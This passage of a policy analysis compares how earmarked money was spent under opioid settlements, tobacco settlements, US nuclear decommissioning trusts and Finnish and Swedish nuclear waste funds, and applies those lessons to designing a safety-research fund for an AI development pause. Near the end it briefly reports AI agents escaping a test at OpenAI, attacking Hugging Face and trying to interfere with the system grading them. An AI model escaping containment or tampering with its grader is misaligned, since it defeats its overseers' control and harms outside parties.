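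Some of the disputed purchases are also easier to defend than they look. Irvington's officials said their concerts reduced stigma and connected people to treatment, although the state's acting comptroller called the concerts a "waste". Louisville spent more than $1 million on a programme that pays people living on the street to pick up litter and offers them other help. The programme doesn't screen participants for addiction, but about 240 of the 1,800 who took part in 2025 went on to treatment. A spokesman for the mayor said overdose is the leading cause of death among homeless people.

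Critics reply that many local officials know little about addiction and can justify almost any spending by loosely connecting it to addiction. A large study in California found that 37 percent of homeless people had regularly used illicit drugs in the previous six months, so most of the money in a general homelessness programme may go to people who don't have an addiction. Loyd says "People died for this money" and thinks officials should therefore use it to improve the treatment system.

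A stricter list would prevent some waste, but it could also exclude a useful programme that nobody had thought of in 2021. Better reporting would help without that drawback, because people can object to what their government buys only if they can find out about it. In Buffalo, New York, people objected when the city used settlement money for police equipment and snowblowers, and later rounds paid for recovery coaches and better clinics, according to Common Dreams' *Opioid Settlement Funds Belong to the Public*, an article sympathetic to the critics.

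### Have the rules worked better than tobacco's?

A much larger share of the opioid money than of the tobacco money seems to be reaching its stated purpose. GAO found that states gave 3.5 percent of their tobacco money to tobacco control from 2000 to 2005. That category included preventing smoking and helping smokers quit, so the closest opioid equivalents are prevention and addiction treatment. Together these received about 32 percent of the trackable opioid money in 2024, or about 42 percent if overdose reversal is included.

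The comparison is less favourable if the stated purpose of the tobacco lawsuits was to recover medical costs. States allocated another 30 percent of their tobacco money to health care, so about a third went to either health care or tobacco control. The two sets of figures also cover different kinds of government and use different methods. But the gap in money for prevention and treatment is probably too large to result only from differences in counting.

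The written rules may explain only part of that gap. Opioid addiction was killing many people when the money arrived, and bereaved families were watching how officials spent it. Governments might have put more into treatment even without an 85 percent minimum.

The database also can't show how much extra treatment the settlements have bought. Singhal's tobacco estimate, about 20 cents for each extra settlement dollar, measured an increase in spending, whereas the opioid figure of 32 percent is a share of the settlement money, some of which has replaced tax revenue. If governments cut their own spending on treatment by half of what they received for it, the real gain would be half what the database suggests.

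These are also early figures. State spending on tobacco prevention rose at first too, but by 2012 it had fallen well below its peak. Opioid payments will continue until at least 2038, and many states are already dealing with inflation and cuts in federal funding.

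## Nuclear funds kept outside the government's budget

Washington, D.C., could plan to use opioid money for costs it already had because the money went through the city's budget. Several funds for nuclear cleanup are kept outside the government's budget. In the United States, reactor owners have trusts that pay for dismantling their plants, while the federal government holds the fees for disposing of their spent fuel. Finland and Sweden keep money for both jobs in funds outside the state budget. In October 2026, Finland granted the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository.

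### American decommissioning trusts

Decommissioning means removing a closed reactor's radioactive parts and cleaning up the site so that the owner can give up its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to show that they will have the money for this. Most use a trust, in which an outside trustee, usually a bank, holds the money and the owner can't spend it on other business. Where a state commission sets electricity prices, customers have usually paid the contributions through their bills.

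The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a formula to set the minimum amount. For a large pressurized water reactor, the most common American type, it is:

*minimum = $105 million × (0.65 × labour + 0.13 × energy + 0.22 × waste burial)*

Each term in brackets is that cost as a multiple of its 1986 level. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and waste burial fifteen times as much, the minimum is about $590 million. The owner can hold less than this now, because it may assume its money will grow by up to 2 percent a year after inflation. An owner with $400 million and twenty years left on its licence would have enough. Owners of operating reactors report their balances to the Commission at least every two years.

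Congress does not vote on withdrawals. In this example, the owner could spend 3 percent of the minimum, about $18 million, on planning. It could spend another 20 percent once the reactor had closed and 90 days had passed since the Commission received its decommissioning plan. It could use the rest after submitting a detailed cost estimate for the site.

The trusts can invest in shares, and recent gains have been large. The investment consulting firm Callan (2026) studied 51 utilities that own all or part of the country's 94 operating reactors and 14 closed ones. Their trusts held $81 billion in 2022, or 82.5 percent of the estimated cost of decommissioning, and $100 billion in 2024, or 99.6 percent.

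Most of the improvement came from the stock market. The S&P 500 index rose by 58 percent over 2023 and 2024, while estimated costs rose by only 2.3 percent. Owners contributed $163 million in 2024, less than 1 percent of the two-year increase in the balance. The gains could reverse. If the trusts had 60 percent of their money in shares and share prices fell by 30 percent, they would lose $18 billion and fall back to covering about 82 percent of estimated costs.

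The national total also combines owners in different positions. Investor-owned utilities had 103.7 percent of what they needed, while public power utilities had 76.4 percent. Callan's figures imply a surplus of roughly $3 billion for the first group and a shortfall of about the same size for the second, and one owner's surplus can't pay for another's cleanup. But many of these reactors will run for years, so a trust that is short today still has time to grow.

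### Spending the trusts on fuel storage

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't count storing spent fuel as decommissioning, so an owner normally can't use the trust for it. But owners of closed plants have to keep paying for storage because the federal government has not taken their fuel. The Commission has exempted some owners after concluding that enough money would remain for the cleanup. These owners can pay for storage from the trust right away instead of waiting for damages from the government.

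Vermont objected to an exemption for the Vermont Yankee plant, and Massachusetts objected to one for Pilgrim. Both states worried that fuel storage could use up money needed for the cleanup, particularly if the fuel stayed on site longer than the owner expected. The owners could reply that someone has to pay for safe storage and that an unused surplus benefits no one.

The effect on a trust depends on what its owner does with any damages it later wins. Suppose an owner takes $100 million from its trust for storage and then recovers $100 million from the government. If the owner returns the money to the trust, the withdrawal was in effect a loan. If it pays the money to shareholders, the trust has lost $100 million meant for cleanup, and the government's failure to spend one earmarked fund has led to the diversion of another.

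### Finland's reserve fund

Finland makes the companies that produce nuclear waste responsible for disposing of it. Two power companies, TVO and Fortum, own Posiva, which built the repository. The state's National Nuclear Waste Management Fund mainly holds money in case the state has to take over the work, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (2024). The companies pay for disposal themselves as long as they are carrying it out.

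Finland's nuclear waste reserve was about €3.0 billion at the end of 2025 (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö (2026), *Valtion ydinjätehuoltorahaston tilinpäätös 2025 vahvistettu*), up from €2.6 billion in 2018 (Väätäinen (2018), in *Nuclear Waste Management Fund*). Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment says the reserve covers the remaining cost of managing all the nuclear waste the country has produced so far, including the cost of dismantling its existing plants.

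The Nuclear Energy Act on Finlex, Finland's legal database, requires each company to submit a waste management plan every three years, with an outline of the next six years. The companies estimate the cost of the remaining work, and the ministry confirms how much each must have in the fund. This amount rises as reactors produce more waste and falls as the companies dispose of it.

Suppose a company has €1 billion of work left and €1 billion in the fund. Over a year it completes €50 million of the work, while its reactor produces waste that will cost €20 million to manage. It then has €970 million of work left and can get €30 million back. This gives the company a financial reason to do the work, and legislators can't improve the state budget by delaying it.

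Keeping the fund outside the budget did not stop the companies or the state from borrowing from it. *Valtion ydinjätehuoltorahaston sijoitustoiminnan kehittäminen* (Liukko, Mäkipää and Kumpula, 2019) describes the rules then in force, which let a company borrow up to 75 percent of its share and let the state borrow the other 25 percent plus whatever the companies did not borrow. With €2.6 billion in the fund, the companies could have borrowed €1.95 billion and the state €650 million, leaving nothing to invest elsewhere.

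Lending to the companies is an odd use for a reserve that protects the state against their failure, because a company in trouble might be unable to repay its loan just when the state needed the money. Finland therefore requires borrowers to provide security, and companies must also provide it for any costs that the fund doesn't yet cover. In the United States, by contrast, a reactor owner's decommissioning trust can't invest in the owner's securities if no state commission sets the owner's electricity prices.

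Liukko and her colleagues wrote their report for a ministry working group that included both power companies. The companies wanted better returns because the fund's profits are added to their shares of the fund. The group suggested limiting loans to the companies to 60 percent of the fund, for example, and putting at least 20 percent into government bonds. By 2023 the fund was also using asset managers to invest in stocks and bonds.

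Much of the Finnish fund has therefore consisted of promises to repay, as the American Nuclear Waste Fund does. But Finland has a strong means of enforcing the companies' obligations, because they need a licence to run a reactor. If a company's failure to provide the money seriously endangers the aims of the Nuclear Energy Act, the government must cancel its licence. The government must first give the company reasonable time to fix the problem, but it doesn't have to pay compensation if it cancels the licence.

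The government can also take over the waste if a company falls so far behind schedule that it seems unable to finish the work. Otherwise the company remains responsible until the nuclear regulator, STUK, confirms that the company has permanently disposed of the waste, and until the company has paid the state a lump sum for monitoring. Some of these rules may soon change, because Finland is replacing the whole Act, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Government Decree on Nuclear Facilities* (2026).

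### The repository at Olkiluoto

The Finnish government granted Posiva a licence to operate its spent fuel repository on 22 October 2026, according to the company's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). The repository lies more than 400 metres underground on the island of Olkiluoto. It can hold spent fuel containing 6,500 tonnes of uranium, which would fill about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Disposing of that many canisters at the planned maximum of 60 a year would take at least 55 years, and operations may continue into the 2120s.

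No spent fuel is in the repository yet. STUK must do a final inspection before Posiva can start disposal, and Posiva has given no detailed schedule. It drilled the first hole for a canister of spent fuel in August 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026).

Finland's project is also late. Construction at the site began 22 years before the licence, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). When the government approved the full repository in November 2015, it was expected to open around 2023, according to Rosendahl's *Finland approves underground nuclear waste storage plan*. Posiva applied for its operating licence in December 2021. The ministry asked STUK for an opinion by the end of 2023, but STUK did not publish its safety assessment until August 2026.

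STUK had blamed the delay partly on "deficiencies and inconsistencies" in Posiva's material (World Nuclear News' *Regulator in final stages of Finnish repository licence review*). Reliable funding could not make the safety case complete, but the delay is still much shorter than the American one.

### Sweden's fee and guarantees

Sweden also leaves the work to a company that the nuclear industry owns, called SKB. Every three years SKB estimates the cost of the remaining work. The Swedish National Debt Office, which manages the state's borrowing, reviews the estimate and proposes a fee for each reactor owner. The government then sets the fees for the next three years. In simplified form, the calculation is:

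*fee per kilowatt-hour = (remaining cost − money in the fund) ÷ expected future electricity*

Suppose an owner faces 30 billion kronor of future costs, has 24 billion in the fund and expects to generate 150 billion kilowatt-hours. If we ignore interest, it must pay 0.04 kronor per kilowatt-hour to raise the missing 6 billion. If the cost estimate rises to 33 billion, the next fee rises to 0.06 kronor. The American fee stayed at the same rate for as long as utilities paid it.

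A separate government agency holds the money, which came to roughly 80 billion kronor in the early 2020s. The Swedish fund reimburses owners for approved work as it proceeds. Unlike Finnish companies, owners can't borrow from the fund, and they must give the state guarantees as well as paying the fee. One guarantee covers the risk that a reactor closes early. In the example, an owner whose reactor closed after generating half the expected electricity would have paid only 3 billion of the missing 6 billion kronor, and the state could use the guarantee to collect the rest. Another guarantee covers the risk that the work costs more than expected.

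SKB applied for permission to build a repository at Forsmark in 2011. In 2015 Posiva described Sweden as only a few years behind Finland. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court said the government should not approve the plan without more evidence on how the copper canisters would corrode. The government approved it in January 2022, almost eleven years after the application. Construction began in 2025, according to insider.gr's *Φινλανδία*, and will probably take at least ten years.

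### Fund design or willing hosts?

Finland and Sweden differ from the United States in much more than where they keep the money:

| | United States | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Federal government | Company owned by reactor owners | Company owned by the nuclear industry |
| Permission to spend | Yearly vote of Congress | Companies spend their own money | Officials approve claims under standing law |
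| Proposed host | State with no commercial reactors | Municipality with reactors | Municipality with reactors |
| Local refusal | Congress can override it | Stops the project | Stops the project, with narrow exceptions |
| Planned capacity (tonnes) | 70,000 | 6,500 | About 12,000 |

Any of these differences could help explain why the two Nordic countries have made more progress. The municipality of Eurajoki, which includes Olkiluoto, already depended on its nuclear plant for jobs and taxes when its council accepted the repository in 2000. A smaller repository is also easier to build. Finnish law banned exports of nuclear waste from 1996, which gave the companies another reason to proceed because Fortum's predecessor could no longer send its spent fuel to Russia.

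Sweden provides better evidence on consent because it tried several places under the same basic funding system. Voters in the northern municipalities of Storuman (1995) and Malå (1997) rejected further work on a repository in referendums, and SKB left both and concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. Östhammar, where the Forsmark plant stands, consented in 2020. Money from the fund was available throughout, but SKB could not go ahead until it found a community that agreed.

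The Finnish public may have played a less active part in consenting to the repository than the outcome suggests. In a chapter on Finnish waste management, Vehmas reports that public participation in Posiva's licensing was limited and that various social scientists considered it ineffective. Finland tried to strengthen the public's role when it revised its environmental assessment law in 2017. Despite this limited participation, the municipality could have refused the repository, a power that Nevada never had over Yucca Mountain.

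Germany has a well-protected nuclear waste fund but no repository. In 2017 its nuclear companies paid about €24.1 billion into a public foundation separate from the federal budget, and the government took over storing and disposing of their waste. The government had already restarted its search for a site after decades of opposition to Gorleben, the previous candidate. It had hoped to choose a new site by 2031, but in 2022 the federal company in charge of the search said this could take until at least 2046. Decades of delay came before the foundation existed, but its money has not made a site easier to find.

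The American decommissioning trusts can be compared with the Nuclear Waste Fund within one country. By 2007 the owners of Connecticut Yankee, Maine Yankee and Yankee Atomic had dismantled their plants and cleaned up most of each site, but the fuel was still stored there. The owners could spend the decommissioning money in their trusts, while the disposal fees were in the Nuclear Waste Fund. Dismantling was also much easier politically, because people who live near a closed reactor usually want it gone, and the owners didn't have to persuade another state to accept a repository.

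Fund design probably matters most once a community has agreed to host a repository, because the work then has to continue through many elections. Finland's parliament approved the Olkiluoto repository in 2001 and did not have to vote each year on money to build it, whereas Congress did for Yucca Mountain.

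## What these cases imply for a fund tied to an AI pause

No government appears to have created a fund for safety work during a pause or slowdown in AI development, and no published proposal describes one in detail. The closest proposals would require AI companies to reserve part of their computing power for safety research, or would increase public funding for a small federal office that works with those companies on safety.

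### What people have proposed

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (full text reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wanted preparation, not an immediate slowdown, and they did not say who would pay for the work to be done in the extra time.

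Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Developers would have to use that time for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He also wanted more time for testing models and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

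In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He set out five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing, but do not include a fund.

When a fund paid out would depend on whether AI developers paused or only slowed down. Anthropic has promised that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. A fund that opened only when all training stopped would release nothing during a slowdown like Anthropic's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI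 slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. A law creating a fund would therefore have to define the event that releases the money.

The most specific earmark is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their compute, the processing power of their chips, to safety research and publish the results. The minimum would start at about 5 percent and might rise to 25 percent. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. The group lists taxes and subsidies as other possible tools but doesn't develop them.

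Others have suggested fixed shares. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to align superintelligent AI, over four years (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In 2024 Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, should pay for safety research.

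Gan's own paper compares two ways to find extra compute for safety during a slowdown. A company can take it from customers, who get less service now, or from research on more capable models, which delays those models. The delay also hurts customers, because the company could use the research compute to serve them once the research was finished. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers does less harm if they would eventually receive more than 63.5 percent of the compute. That threshold depends mainly on how long a cut in research delays new models, how much the extra compute improves safety, and how much customers value the service they lose.

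Proposals in Congress involve much less money or serve other purposes:

- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill with $300 million over three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).
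- The think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.
- Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the stock of AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. A federal fund would hold the shares and make cash payments to every American, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).
- Anthropic's draft federal bill would require safety tests, public reports and outside reviews. The law firm Baker Botts lists no fund among its provisions in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

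President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what they will do about AI.

### How the existing funds compare

| Fund | Who holds the money | Who must vote to release it | What protects it | Who can sue or otherwise enforce the rules | Result |
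|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Waste Fund | US Treasury | Congress, every year | Federal statute | Utilities and state regulators | $51.4 billion and no repository |
| 1998 tobacco settlement | State governments | State legislatures | No spending rule in the settlement | States and tobacco companies | 3.5 percent to tobacco control, 2000–2005 |
| Illinois tobacco bonds | Trustee for bondholders | Nobody | Contract | Bondholders | Payments go straight to investors |
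| Ohio tobacco foundation | State treasurer, outside the treasury | Foundation's board | State statute | Foundation and two former smokers sued and lost | Legislature abolished it and took most of the money |
| Oklahoma tobacco trust | The trust's investment board | The trust's directors | State constitution | The trust itself | $2.2 billion, with the earnings going to health |
| Opioid settlements | State and local governments | State and local governments | Contract, often with an 85 percent minimum | States, companies and some local governments | About 32 percent of tracked 2024 money to treatment and prevention |
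| US decommissioning trusts | Outside trustee, usually a bank | Nobody | Federal licensing rules | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 99.6 percent of estimated costs in 2024 |
| Finland's nuclear reserve | State fund outside the budget | Nobody | Standing law and reactor licences | Government, by cancelling a licence | Repository licensed in October 2026 |
| Sweden's nuclear fund | Separate government agency | Nobody, but officials approve claims | Standing law and owners' guarantees | State, by using the guarantees | Repository construction began in 2025 |

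Earmarked money has generally been spent as intended more reliably where no legislature votes on each withdrawal. Ohio is the exception, because its legislature could abolish the board that controlled the money. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, since Finland and Sweden also had communities willing to host their repositories, and people near a closed reactor usually want it dismantled.

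### Releasing the money without a fresh vote

Congress could stop funding the Yucca Mountain project without repealing the law behind it, because the project needed a new appropriation every year. By contrast, owners of closed reactors can draw on their decommissioning trusts under standing rules, and many have dismantled their plants.

A yearly vote would do even more damage to an AI fund, because a pause might last only two years. Suppose a pause begins in January, Congress appropriates the first money in October, and an agency takes another six months to choose projects and sign contracts. Research would then begin 15 months into the 24-month pause. If the agency spends $10 billion a year from that point, it will have spent $7.5 billion of a $20 billion fund when the pause ends, even if nobody diverts any money.

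Congress could avoid the delay by writing a standing appropriation into the law that creates the levy. This would be easier than repairing the fund later, because under the pay-as-you-go rule the new income could offset the new spending if both were in the same law. By the time Congress considered making the Nuclear Waste Fund's spending mandatory, budget officials had already counted the fees for years, so the fees could no longer offset that spending.

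A standing appropriation would weaken Congress's control over a large sum, so a time limit would be sensible. Similarly, the audit rules in the Obernolte and Trahan draft expire after three years unless Congress renews them. Congress could also cap how much the fund releases each quarter.

Someone would still have to declare that a pause had begun. Under the Frontier Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. A law could open the fund automatically when the secretary ordered a suspension. But a secretary who opposed the spending might then hesitate to order one, and a voluntary slowdown by companies would not open the fund.

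Some of the money would also do more good if spent before a pause. The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government try a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, because they need to work out the publication rules. IFP wants an industry consortium to develop ways to verify what companies do with their chips, including a data centre that outsiders can fully check. If a fund waited for an official pause, evaluators might spend much of the first year hiring staff and building these tools.

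### Keeping the money outside the budget

If AI companies paid a levy to the Treasury, the unspent money would lower the deficit, so Congress would have the same reason to delay spending it as it had with the nuclear waste fees.

A fund tied to an AI pause could be held outside the government, as the nuclear decommissioning trusts are. Each AI company could deposit money with a bank, which would release it only for safety work that a regulator had approved. The company could not spend the deposit on training a new model, and Congress could not count it as government income. Alternatively, the money could go to an independent foundation like the one that tobacco companies had to fund under the 1998 settlement.

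AI companies would find it harder to set up such a fund by themselves. Competitors who agree to slow down together could break US antitrust law, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and the existing exemption for joint research gives them only partial protection. A fund within such an agreement could face the same problem. Government involvement would reduce the risk, and Congress could pass an exemption.

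A pause would probably reduce the value of AI companies' shares just when a fund needed to sell them. A fund like the one Sanders proposes, which would hold half of each company's stock, would therefore be a poor reserve. Lending the money back to AI companies, as Finland's fund has done with its power companies, carries a similar risk. Cash and short-term government bonds would earn less but would be available when researchers needed the money.

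The AI Futures Project's compute minimum avoids most of these problems because no money changes hands. Unused computing time can't be stored, so no balance builds up for a legislature to take. But a company could still divert the compute by calling its ordinary research "safety research". The project thinks regulators would struggle to tell the two apart, because much research mixes both.

The proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results. A company that secretly used the compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and then have to share the benefit with its competitors. Because researchers might avoid using a company's best methods in safety experiments for fear of revealing them, auditors could approve exceptions. The minimum would start so low that companies could misuse all of it without doing much harm.

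### Making the protection hard to remove

Ohio's tobacco foundation had only a statute to protect it, while Oklahoma's trust had the state constitution.

An AI fund is unlikely to get constitutional protection in the United States. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which would probably take longer than the pause. A federal statute is more realistic, and it may be enough for a short fund. Ohio's legislature had eight years to change its mind, whereas a two-year pause could begin and end within a single Congress if it were timed well. A fund that Congress created in the autumn of 2026, for example, would have faced new majorities in both houses within months.

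Contracts could add some protection. If the fund had already signed two-year agreements with research groups, a later Congress that abolished it would still owe those groups money or damages. This resembles Gordon's proposal that Congress promise to pay outside parties for specified work. But money under contract is harder to move to a better project.

A company's own pledge offers the least protection. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. The company did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, which must have been expensive. But a company that reserves compute voluntarily can stop reserving it at any time.

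Precise wording would help whatever form of protection the fund had. The tobacco settlement referred to "significant funding" for public health, a phrase no court could have turned into a sum. A clause that gave outside evaluators 20 percent of every payment within 90 days would be much easier to enforce. The law would also need to bar the use of the fund's money to replace existing spending, as Washington, D.C.'s opioid law does. In Gan's reference scenario, a company running at full speed already uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, so it could meet a 5 percent minimum without adding any safety research.

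### Giving someone the right to sue

The utilities enforced the government's contract and won billions of dollars, and state regulators helped end a fee that the Department of Energy could not justify, but the fuel stayed at the power plants. A right to sue protects the interests of whoever sues, and those may differ from the purpose of the fund.

AI companies that paid a levy would have good reason to sue over its size and to ask for their money back, but less reason to sue because a government had funded too little interpretability research. The people the research was meant to protect would find it very hard to sue. Like the smokers who sued in Ohio, they would have no individual claim to the money, since nobody can identify the victims of an AI disaster that safety research would have prevented.

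A law could give the right to sue to an organization that wants the research done. Oklahoma's trust successfully sued to protect its own directors, and the board of an AI fund could have the same power. Research groups with signed contracts could sue for payment. State attorneys general might also have a role, as they do under the opioid settlements, though the attorneys general of New Jersey and New York have not stopped every doubtful purchase.

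Evaluators' pay is a good test case for who should control the money. Anthropic's draft bill could allow AI companies to pay the salaries of the evaluators who check them, a conflict of interest according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. A fund could instead collect the money from the companies and pay the evaluators itself. If a company withheld its payment, the fund could sue, and evaluators would not risk their salaries by reporting honestly.

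Lawsuits are slow compared with a two-year pause. The challenge to the nuclear waste fee took about three years, and Ohio's case took more than two and a half, with the money frozen for much of that time. A similar freeze would leave an AI fund useless until the pause was over. Oklahoma's court did better by suspending the new law within weeks, which let the trust keep operating. An AI statute could require courts to decide such cases quickly and let existing grants continue until they rule.

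### The balance when the pause ends

The Nuclear Waste Fund had no rule for what should happen if the government abandoned the repository, so its balance kept growing after the project closed.

An AI pause could also end without reaching its goal. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States slowed down alone, it could gain about a year at most before China caught up. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Washington might therefore end a pause because China was close, even if researchers had not finished.

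A pause might also last much longer than its founders expected. Under Plan A, a separate proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree to stop frontier development for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View*. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. A fund with money for two years would then run out, and each country's legislature would have to decide whether to pay more.

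Whoever receives the unspent money has a stake in when the pause ends. If it goes back to the companies, they gain by delaying research and ending the pause early. If it goes to the general budget, legislators gain in the same way. If researchers keep it only while the pause continues, they have a reason to argue for a longer pause.

A fixed wind-down period would reduce these incentives. If $6 billion remained when training resumed, the law could give the fund 18 months to spend it on monitoring the new training runs and finishing existing projects, whatever the reason for the restart. Any remainder could go to a permanent testing office such as CAISI. The payers would get nothing back, so they would gain little by blocking a good project.

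A pause fund could also follow Finland's model, in which companies can take money out of the reserve as they complete the work it covers. An AI company might deposit $1 billion and recover $300 million after paying for $300 million of approved tests. This would work for tasks that a regulator can count, such as placing evaluators inside a company. It would work badly for alignment because nobody can measure how much of the problem remains, whereas Finland's regulator can count canisters of spent fuel.

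### An illustration with $10 billion a year

Suppose a levy raises $10 billion a year for two years. Nobody has proposed such a levy, and its yearly revenue would be about 120 times the annual budget that IFP wants for CAISI. The table applies the ratios from the earlier funds to the $20 billion total.

| Ratio from an earlier fund | Percent | Billions of dollars out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Waste Fund spending, as a share of fees and interest, 1983–2015 | 18 | 3.6 |
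| State spending on tobacco prevention, as a share of tobacco revenue, 2026 | 3.4 | 0.68 |
| Nuclear Waste Fund spending, as a share of fees alone, 1983–2015 | 35 | 7.0 |
| Opioid money for treatment and prevention, 2024 | 32 | 6.4 |

None of these figures is a forecast for an AI pause fund. The 18 percent counts as income three decades of interest that Congress did not spend, whereas a two-year fund would earn very little interest. Leaving out the interest almost doubles the ratio. The nuclear ratio also changed over time. In 1987 Congress appropriated more from the fund than the utilities paid in, so anyone judging by that year alone would expect an AI fund to spend all its income.

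The 3.4 percent figure is even less suitable as a prediction, because the revenue used to calculate it includes tobacco taxes and the settlement had no spending rule. It is a reasonable warning only for a levy that goes to general budgets without conditions.

All four figures also leave out how much the spending adds to what would have been spent anyway. If AI companies already spent $2 billion a year on safety research and stopped when the grants arrived, a fund that paid out its full $10 billion in a year would increase total spending by $8 billion. A fund could also spend everything on useful projects without producing enough knowledge for anyone to resume training safely.

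### Where the comparison is weak

The earlier funds had decades to build up a balance. Ohio's foundation lost its money because it had saved for years, and the Nuclear Waste Fund became an attractive source of cash only after it had grown. An AI fund would have much less time, so late payment is a bigger danger than diversion. The short timeline also makes an endowment a bad choice. Oklahoma's trust spends about 4 percent of its fund a year. At that rate, a $20 billion endowment would release $1.6 billion over two years, even if it were fully funded on the first day.

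Gan's model gives another reason to spend early. Knowledge from safety research reduces the danger from every later AI model, so a discovery in the first month protects more than the same discovery in the twentieth. Gan's baseline assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if a company runs at full speed. Taking compute from customers and using more of it early cuts this to 51 percent. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan presents these as results of a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk, and someone who thinks the danger is tiny would expect much smaller benefits.

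Money may also be less scarce than people and chips. The repository needed billions of dollars for tunnels, canisters and railways, and the department could have bought most of these if Congress had let it. IFP describes the talent and compute at frontier companies as scarce. If 3,000 people can do useful safety research and each can spend $1 million a year well, they would use $3 billion of a $10 billion budget. The rest might raise their salaries without producing much more research.

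A pause could ease the shortage by freeing people who would otherwise build stronger models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that many more people would work on these problems during a short pause. That seems plausible, but a specialist in training large models may need months to become useful in another field. The fund could pay people to start learning before the pause, which is another reason not to wait.

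The rules of the pause would determine how companies use their chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two versions. In the first, companies stop all research and use all their compute to serve customers. In the second, they serve customers as before and move the compute used for capability research to safety research. With the shares in Gan's scenario, the second version would raise safety research from 5 to 55 percent of a company's compute.

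The AI Futures Project suggests the first version as a quick stopgap because it is easier to check, though it would prefer to allow safety research if regulators could find a way. Under the stopgap, a company's own safety team would have no compute for experiments. Researchers with grants could presumably still rent existing models as outside customers, but they could not buy time on the company's chips for training experiments. The wording of the pause could therefore matter more to these researchers than the size of the fund.

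The best use of a pause fund's money could also change from month to month, whereas the nuclear waste programme could plan around the same fuel for decades, and smoking harms people today in much the same ways as it did in 1998. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to interfere with the system grading them. A list of research priorities from June might have given little attention to large groups of agents working together.

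An AI fund would therefore need short grants and a board that could change its priorities quickly. Oklahoma's constitution is a useful precedent because it sets strict rules for who directs the state's tobacco settlement trust and for how long, but lets them choose among a broad range of health programmes.

### The case against ring-fencing

Opponents of a dedicated fund could first object that it is too rigid. Legislators would have to choose the amount before they knew how useful the research would be. If researchers soon ran out of good ideas, the fund might have to keep paying for poor ones with money that could have gone to hospitals or cyber defences.

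Gan's results weaken this objection in one respect. In the model, a regulator who commits a constant share of compute to safety research before knowing how productive it will be loses little compared with one who knows in advance. The loss grows if safety research also makes AI systems more capable, as the AI Futures Project thinks some of it probably will. Gan also treats safety research as a single activity, so the model can't measure the loss from being locked into the wrong kind. A board with broad powers would handle that risk better than a fixed list of projects.

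Waste is a more serious worry. When officials have to spend a large sum quickly on a loosely defined purpose, they will make mistakes, and some applicants will describe their existing work as safety research. Opioid settlement money paid for concerts and gym equipment under a list of more than 100 suggested uses. An AI fund might waste a larger share, because few officials can judge the research.

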